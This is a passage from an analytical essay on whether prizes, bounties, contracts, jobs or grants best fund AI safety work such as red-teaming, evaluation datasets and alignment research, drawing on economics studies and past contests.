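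A sponsor that relies on one model will miss whatever that model misses. Several other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl before the Mythos scan, and outside researchers kept finding flaws after it. The best arrangement is probably to run the standard tools first, then offer a bounty with higher rewards for the flaws they missed. Hunters would have to trust the sponsor when it said a flaw had already been found. To earn that trust, the sponsor could publish a cryptographic commitment to its list of known flaws before the bounty opens, as one of the hidden-trigger contests did with its answer.

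### Checking in the three kinds of safety work

In adversarial testing, software can do most of the checking, as it does on Gray Swan's Arena. Entrants submit the exact input, a program runs it 20 times, and staff review only the inputs that work often enough. If the 20 runs cost 50 cents in total and 5 percent of inputs work, the sponsor pays $10 in computing for each working jailbreak. At these prices, a sponsor has little reason to require deposits or a long track record, since those requirements would turn away honest testers without affecting attackers.

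The sponsor still needs a chemist to judge dangerous answers, because entrants can learn to satisfy an automatic judge, as some did in Anthropic's first round. The sponsor can save the chemist time by sending her only the inputs that pass the automatic test. It can also run its own automated attacks to find ordinary jailbreaks and keep the prize money for universal ones.

Dataset contests are more vulnerable to AI-written entries because a model can write 500 specialist questions overnight, while an expert might need an hour to check each one. The sponsor can ask the expert to check 20 at random, which takes 20 hours instead of 500, and reject the whole set if two or more are wrong. A set with 2 percent wrong answers will pass about 94 percent of the time, while one with 20 percent wrong will pass about 7 percent of the time. Entrants who know the rule also have a reason to check their own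 questions first.

The sponsor could generate the questions with its own model and spend the prize money on experts to check them. A contest is more useful when entrants are asked for something that model wouldn't produce, such as a kind of failure that nobody has thought to test for.

Alignment contests are the hardest to judge because, except for computer-checked proofs, no quick test separates a promising proposal from a fluent but empty one. At three hours each, the 197 proposals the Alignment Research Center received would have taken about 590 hours to judge. If AI tools had brought in ten times as many, one person would have needed almost three years of full-time work to judge them.

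Reputation thresholds would reduce how much judges have to read, but they would also shut out the unknown people an alignment contest is supposed to find. GitHub's allowance of four first reports is a better precedent. A sponsor could let anyone send one entry of up to two pages, stating the claim that judges should try to disprove. It could then accept longer or additional entries only from people whose first entry was worth reading.

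## When is a contract or a job better than a prize?

A sponsor that pays two people by the day only has to read two people's work. But it has to choose those two people and pay them even if they find nothing. Whether this is better than a prize depends largely on what the sponsor already knows.

### What the sponsor knows

Economists have treated the choice as an information problem at least since Wright (1983) compared patents, prizes and research contracts in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*. *Prizes vs Patents*, which summarises this literature, concludes that the best mechanism depends on what the sponsor knows.

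Suppose a sponsor wants 500 test questions of a familiar kind that any competent team could write for $20,000. It can sign a contract for that amount. If it wants four equally good teams to compete instead, it has to offer a prize of at least $80,000, because each team has a one-in-four chance of winning, and it would get four similar datasets when it needed only one.

Now suppose one team has a method that cuts the cost to $5,000, and the sponsor doesn't know which team it is. A $15,000 prize would attract that team and nobody else, since the others would lose money even if they won. The sponsor would pay $5,000 less than under the contract. If no such team exists, the sponsor gets nothing and has to start again.

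Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, argue that no single mechanism is best for all research. They distinguish known needs, which a sponsor can state in advance, from scarce ideas, which only one person has thought of. A sponsor can post a prize with a performance standard for a known need, but it can't write the standard for a scarce idea beforehand, so it has to judge the idea when it arrives.

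In 2002, Google held a contest for a program that did something interesting with a collection of web pages. The winner combined the pages with census address data so that people could search by area. Any programmer could have built it, so Google mainly gained the idea. A safety sponsor looking for a kind of failure that nobody tests for would also mainly be buying an idea.

Maurer and Scotchmer also point out that a prize has to cover the cost of failed attempts. The American drug companies' trade association estimates that fewer than one in five drug development efforts succeeds, so if only successes earn money, each must earn at least five times the average cost of an effort. Likewise, if testing an alignment idea takes $40,000 worth of work and one in ten ideas succeeds, a prize for success must be worth $400,000. Ten contracts at $40,000 each would cost the sponsor the same, and no researcher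 would risk losing half a year's income.

So a prize isn't cheaper just because the sponsor pays only for success. Its advantages are that the sponsor doesn't have to pick the ten researchers or check that they are working. The second advantage can be important, because a sponsor that reimburses costs can't easily tell necessary spending from waste. Maurer and Scotchmer imagine a researcher who goes to the beach while claiming to attend conferences.

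A prize works only if entrants trust the sponsor to pay. Maurer and Scotchmer conclude that this requires an outside enforcer, such as a court, that can observe something about the result's merits. A contract that pays for results has the same requirement. If nobody can verify whether a new alignment method works, the sponsor can only pay for people's time, through a job, a grant or a contract by the day.

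### The parts of a job that nobody measures

A bounty usually pays a red teamer only for the jailbreaks she finds. Her work also includes recording which attacks failed, explaining why others worked, and testing dull parts of the system that someone should check.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) showed that when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only one, strong pay for that part draws effort away from the rest. Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak every five hours and earns $500 for each. She earns $100 an hour for attacking and nothing for writing up failures, so she will spend her whole 40-hour week attacking. Raising the reward to $1,000 gives her even less reason to write up failures.

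An employer can avoid this by paying a flat wage, so that no part of the job pays better than another. But the worker then has less reason to work hard on any part of it. The argument assumes that people on a flat wage will still do a reasonable amount of work, which seems likely if they care about AI safety and want to keep their jobs.

Holmström and Milgrom's model also suggests giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A sponsor could leave the attacks to bounty hunters and employ someone to record what the hunters covered and test what they missed.

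### Paying through an early failure

Manso (*Motivating Innovation*, 2011) studied how to pay someone to try a new method when a familiar one is available. He found that the best pay scheme tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, while paying well for later success.

Suppose a researcher spends a year on ways to detect deception in models. In each half of the year, a familiar method has a 50 percent chance of producing a useful result. A new method has a 30 percent chance of working, and if it works, it produces a useful result in both halves. If she tries the new method in the first half and it fails, she goes back to the familiar one for the second.

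| What the sponsor pays | Average pay if she starts with the familiar method | Average pay if she starts with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for a success in either half | $10,000 | $9,500 |
| $20,000 for a success in the second half only | $10,000 | $13,000 |

A researcher who is paid for results every six months does slightly better by avoiding a new method. If the sponsor instead ignores her results from the first six months, she tries it, and the sponsor may gain a method it can use for years.

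The need to allow for early failure is a stronger argument for giving researchers a long time than for employing them. A researcher whose first attempts fail can still win an alignment prize with a deadline in 12 months, but she could lose a job that depends on publishing something every six months. With the prize, however, she has to pay her own rent for the year. A two-year salary solves that, but the sponsor risks finding out late that she has achieved little.

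### The immunology contest

The most detailed comparison between a contest and in-house work comes from biology. The body assembles the gene for each antibody from three shorter segments, adding, deleting and changing some letters. Immunologists want software that identifies the segments in a finished gene. The programs available as benchmarks were MegaBLAST, a standard tool from the American government, and idAb, which the immunology researcher Ramy Arnaout had written.

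For *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (2013), Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues put this task on TopCoder for two weeks with a $6,000 prize pool. The contest appears to be the one Boudreau and Lakhani also used for their experiment on forced disclosure. It drew 733 participants, none of them computational biologists, and 122 of them submitted code a total of 654 times.

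MegaBLAST identified 72 percent of segments correctly, and idAb identified 77 percent. Thirty entrants were more accurate than MegaBLAST, 16 were more accurate than idAb, and eight reached 80 percent, close to the maximum the data allowed. The gains in speed were larger. On a million genes, MegaBLAST took more than four hours and idAb took 47 minutes. Entries at least as accurate as the benchmarks averaged 89 seconds, and the three fastest took 16 seconds.

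Participants reported spending 2,684 hours on their entries, so the $6,000 in prize money came to about $2.24 an hour. At $50 an hour, the same time would have cost $134,200. The sponsors paid less because the entrants had other reasons to take part or hoped to win.

The $6,000 does not include the work of preparing the problem. Lakhani and colleagues first restated it without the biology, so that entrants saw a puzzle about strings of letters built from three known sets of shorter strings. They then made test data and kept part of it hidden for the final ranking, as Kaggle does. They warn that entrants will find and exploit any accidental pattern in such data. Finally, they wrote a scoring formula that combined accuracy and speed.

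Other contests have needed similar preparation. For a genetics problem described in *Stepwise Distributed Open Innovation Contests for Software Development*, the organisers extracted one function from a program of about 98,000 lines so that entrants could understand and run it quickly.

Nobody hired a developer to work on the immunology problem alongside the contest, so the result doesn't show that a prize works better than hiring someone. Arnaout had written idAb for his own research, without the contest's scoring formula as a target. Lakhani told R&D World that a life scientist would normally hire a postdoctoral researcher for such work, and that it could take well over a year. But a good contractor given the simplified problem, the test data and the scoring formula might have finished much sooner.

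A later contest gives some idea of how much ordinary engineering could have achieved. *Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions* (Blasco, Endres and colleagues, 2019) describes three TopCoder contests with prize pools between $8,500 and $20,000. In the cheapest, 34 people competed for ten days to speed up a program that groups similar antibodies. The organisers found that translating their program from Python into C++, a faster language, cut the computing time to roughly a tenth. The winner cut it to about one part in 109,000, mostly by noticing that some families of antibodies never belong in the same group and skipping those comparisons. A contractor would surely have found the first improvement, but the sponsor might have had to hire several before one found the second.

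NASA had a similar experience when it asked for an algorithm to choose the contents of an emergency medical kit for space. Harvard Magazine (2016) reported that a TopCoder contest with $25,000 in prizes produced a better and faster solution than NASA's own. But these are all published successes, and organisations have less reason to write about contests that produced nothing useful.

Blasco and colleagues note that the method applies only where entrants can get automatic feedback from a measure of quality that everyone accepts. Some safety work meets that condition. For example, a sponsor with a fixed collection of attacks could run a contest for a program that detects them as accurately as the sponsor's current one but uses a tenth of the computing. The sponsor couldn't run the same contest for a theory of why models deceive, because there is no accepted measure for scoring such theories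 automatically.

### The record of large prizes

Software contests like these are small and last weeks. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review written for Open Philanthropy, covers the evidence on larger contests, concentrating on prizes that set a goal in advance. The reviewers found surprisingly little evidence, and only one study that tried to establish that such prizes cause more innovation. It covered competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939, and in one of its estimates an extra medal was associated with 8 percent more patents. The reviewers trust the direction of that result but doubt that we can learn much from it about modern prizes.

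The economics literature appears to have no clear rule for choosing prizes over grants. The usual advice is to offer a prize when the goal is clear but the way to reach it isn't, or when the market gives people too little reason to work on a problem. AI safety often meets the second condition, but much of alignment research doesn't meet the first.

Some prizes have failed. The Lunar X Prize, sponsored by Google, offered $30 million for a privately funded landing on the Moon. It ended after about ten years without anyone winning the main prize. The economic historian Zorina Khan, whose work the review summarises, argues that Google had by then received a decade of publicity and information from the competitors.

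Khan also found that most prizes offered in the 18th and 19th centuries were never awarded, that judges often made arbitrary decisions, and that many of the organisations that specialised in prizes eventually lost faith in them. Inventors with valuable ideas tended to seek patents instead. Maurer and Scotchmer give the example of John Hyatt, who developed celluloid to win a billiard-ball maker's prize for an ivory substitute, but chose to patent it when he realised how many other uses it had.

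The review also warns that sponsors underestimate the cost of running a prize. It quotes Jim English, who has written a book on cultural prizes, as saying that a $50,000 prize might cost $500,000 a year or more, including publicity, recruiting entrants and administration. This is one person's estimate, and it is probably too high for a contest on a platform that already has members. It would be more realistic for a new prize that has to build its reputation.

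Kudymowa and colleagues guess that entrants in large prizes spend between two and ten times the cash on offer. This looks like a bargain to a sponsor, while Khan counts the losers' spending as a social cost. Her view deserves weight in a field as small as AI safety, where the spending is a bargain only if the entrants come from outside the field. If a $1 million alignment prize attracts $5 million worth of work from people who would otherwise have done other safety research, the prize moves that work to the sponsor's chosen problem without adding any.

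### Six questions for a sponsor

The table applies what we have seen so far to the three kinds of safety work.

| Question | Adversarial testing | Datasets and evaluations | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the sponsor check the result? | Usually, by rerunning the attack, though dangerous answers need an expert | Partly, since samples reveal wrong answers but not missing topics | Rarely, except for formal proofs and planted answers |
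| Is the best worker unknown? | Often | Often for ideas, seldom for checking and upkeep | Often for new ideas, less so for established projects |
| Does the work need secrecy or special access? | Yes for weapons questions and unreleased models | Yes for held-back questions | Sometimes, for access to large models or their training |
| Does the work build on itself? | Somewhat | Yes, once the dataset is in use | Yes |
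| Must workers report negative results? | Yes, if the sponsor will use them to decide on a release | Yes, including models that don't show the expected failure | Yes, because others may repeat a failed approach |
| Who can bear the risk of failure? | Entrants, for a few days' work | Entrants for a short pilot, the sponsor for a full dataset | Mostly the sponsor |
| Reasonable starting point | A bounty for serious failures and a contract for systematic coverage | A contest for ideas and a contract for the rest | Jobs and grants, with prizes for narrow problems or finished work |

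Some of these answers should count more than others. If the sponsor can't check results, a prize for results will go wrong even if the sponsor doesn't know who would do the work best. A need for secrecy matters less, because the sponsor can limit a contest to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. But every restriction excludes some of the unknown talent that justified a contest.

When work builds on earlier work, an employee's advantage over a contestant grows with time. If she spends March learning why a deception detector fails, she can use that knowledge in April, and her colleagues can ask her about it. After a contest, the losers leave with most of what they learned. The sponsor can hold another contest, but the losers may not try as hard. Kudymowa and colleagues cite a study by Hofstetter and colleagues (2017) in which winner-take-all prizes reduced later effort among people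 who had won nothing in the first contest.

### Sixty thousand dollars of red teaming

Suppose a company wants outsiders to attack its safeguards before it releases a model. It could spend $60,000 to hire two testers for 20 days at $1,500 a day each. Or it could put $25,000 into a bounty that pays $2,500 for each of the first ten serious jailbreaks.

To compare the two, assume that each produces ten serious jailbreaks, and that checking a report takes three hours at $100 an hour. Checking the contractors' ten reports brings the cost of the contract to $63,000. If r is the valid-report rate, the company has to check 10/r bounty reports, so the bounty costs

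$25,000 + $3,000/r

| Valid-report rate | Reports to check | Total cost of the bounty | Compared with the $63,000 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 67 | $45,000 | $18,000 cheaper |
| 8% | 125 | $62,500 | About the same |
| 5% | 200 | $85,000 | $22,000 dearer |
| 1% | 1,000 | $325,000 | $262,000 dearer |

The bounty is cheaper only when at least about 8 percent of the reports are valid. Curl's share of valid reports was both above and below that threshold within a single year.

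A bounty can cost less than the contract if software does the first check. Suppose a program reruns every submitted attack for 50 cents each, and only 20 of the 1,000 attacks in the bottom row work often enough to need a human check. The reruns cost $500 and the human checks cost $6,000. The bounty then costs $31,500 in total, half as much as the contract, even though 99 percent of the reports are worthless.

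The comparison so far leaves out what the contractors learn from failed attacks. Suppose they also deliver a record of 30 methods that didn't work, with enough detail to repeat each one. If the company's own staff would otherwise spend six hours testing each method, the record saves $18,000. That equals the bounty's advantage when 15 percent of reports are valid, so the two would be equally good. With automatic checking, the record would have to be worth more than $31,500 for the contract to be the better choice.

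Negative results can be worth far more than the staff time they save if a release depends on them. Suppose the company will release its model only if the estimated chance of a certain flaw falls from 50 percent to below 20 percent. If the flaw existed and contractors had an 80 percent chance of finding it, their finding nothing would lower the estimate enough, but getting no reports from a bounty with only a 20 percent chance of producing one would not.

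However, the contractors might not be that thorough. They work about 320 hours between them, while $25,000 would pay for more than 1,200 hours at the average rate in Anthropic's first jailbreak round. The bounty may well involve more searching than the contract. But the company won't know where people searched, or how well, so it can't safely assume a high chance of detection.

A company that wants honest records of failed attacks can more easily get them by asking people who are paid by the day and would like to work for it again. If it instead paid bounty hunters $100 for each record, they could use a model to write convincing accounts of attacks that nobody tried, and the company would have to check those too.

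The two options also differ if the model turns out to be very robust. If hunters send 100 reports and none is valid, the bounty costs $30,000, all of it for checking, while the contract still costs $60,000. The company would be paying the extra $30,000 for a record of which attacks failed, which may be worth it just before a release but not for a small update.

### Mixed forms

Sponsors can use a contest for the part of the work where they lack information and a contract for the rest. Maurer and Scotchmer describe how the US Air Force did this for the F-22 fighter. In 1981 it asked the industry for ideas, which ranged from an ultra-light aircraft to a 120,000-pound "battle cruiser". It combined the best ideas into a detailed specification and then, in 1986, chose Lockheed and Northrop to compete further.

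A sponsor can also reward the winner with a follow-on contract. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, study a sponsor that needs an idea and then someone to carry it out cheaply. In their model, if the idea is valuable enough, the sponsor does best to favour its inventor when it awards the contract, and to use a cash prize only as a supplement. If the idea is worth less than a certain amount, the sponsor puts the inventor at a disadvantage for the contract, which gives people more reason to aim for good ideas.

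A dataset sponsor could give whoever makes the best pilot the first chance at the contract for the full dataset. The winner would then have a reason to care whether the dataset works even after the prize is paid. But a person with a clever idea for a test may be bad at managing 20 question writers, so the sponsor shouldn't promise the winner the contract unconditionally.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge shows how a sponsor can reduce entrants' risk in stages. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a semifinal in 2024 reduced the field from 42 teams to seven. For the 2025 final, each finalist received $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credits, or $945,000 in total for the seven teams. A small team could therefore compete without paying for its own computing, and the ranking depended less on how much money each team had.

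The stages also let the organisers correct their rules, which a sponsor that announces one prize with one deadline cannot do. In the semifinal, a team had to demonstrate a flaw before it could earn points for fixing it, which hurt systems that were good at fixing flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, the organisers instead tested each repair against every team's demonstrations. They also held three unscored practice rounds so that they and the teams could find problems before the results counted.

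The scoring also penalized incorrect submissions. A team whose submissions were 90 percent accurate on a challenge lost almost nothing, one at 50 percent lost 6 percent of its points, and one at 40 percent lost 13 percent. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − a)⁴, where a is the share of correct submissions. By that formula, a team with 10 percent accuracy would lose about two thirds of its points. Teams could therefore submit some uncertain guesses without losing much, but they had little to gain from submitting everything their systems produced.

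All this took two years and more than 100 collaborating organisations. A sponsor with $250,000 couldn't repeat it but could copy the cheaper parts, such as a practice round and a small computing budget for each finalist.

Other mixed forms begin with an open contest and continue in private. Gray Swan, for instance, uses its public Arena to find skilled testers and offers some of them paid work. Unlike a pure prize, this arrangement lets the sponsor avoid showing dangerous material to strangers and gives good testers income that doesn't depend on winning each month. It also helps with the main weakness of an ordinary contract, because the sponsor has seen the testers' work before hiring them.

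Invitation-only bounties such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's still pay by results but limit who can take part, which reduces the number of bad reports and the risk of leaks. Testers still risk earning nothing and have little reason to record what failed. A sponsor could add a flat fee of, say, $1,000 for every invited tester who completes a set list of attacks and submits her notes.

Microsoft has gone further from prizes by giving researchers unrestricted funding. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced in July 2026 that the company had made gifts to 18 university labs on six continents through its External Red Team Alliance. It set no deliverables because it wanted to support independent research rather than steer it towards product requirements. Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington received $25,000, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support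 through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026). Several of the jailbreak prizes were also $25,000, but Tseng's lab did not have to produce a result before receiving the money.

A gift avoids the weaknesses of prizes that matter most for slow research. The lab can spend a year on an approach that fails, publish the failure and keep the money. It can also study harms that nobody has written a scoring rule for, such as how people misuse technology against someone they live with. However, Microsoft has no guarantee of getting anything useful. A $25,000 gift also won't fund a researcher for a year, so it works best for a lab that can already pay for salaries and equipment.

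The alliance's second part is closer to a contract. Microsoft is building a network of specialists who can join its red teaming when a test involves a language, region or technical field its own staff don't know well. Someone who knows how scams work in a particular language may not think of herself as a red teamer, so she might never respond to an open bounty, whereas Microsoft can find her and ask. But to do that, it has to know what kind of expert it lacks, and at least some of its academic gifts went to people it already knew. Tseng, one recipient, had been a postdoctoral fellow at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to the company's AI safety work.
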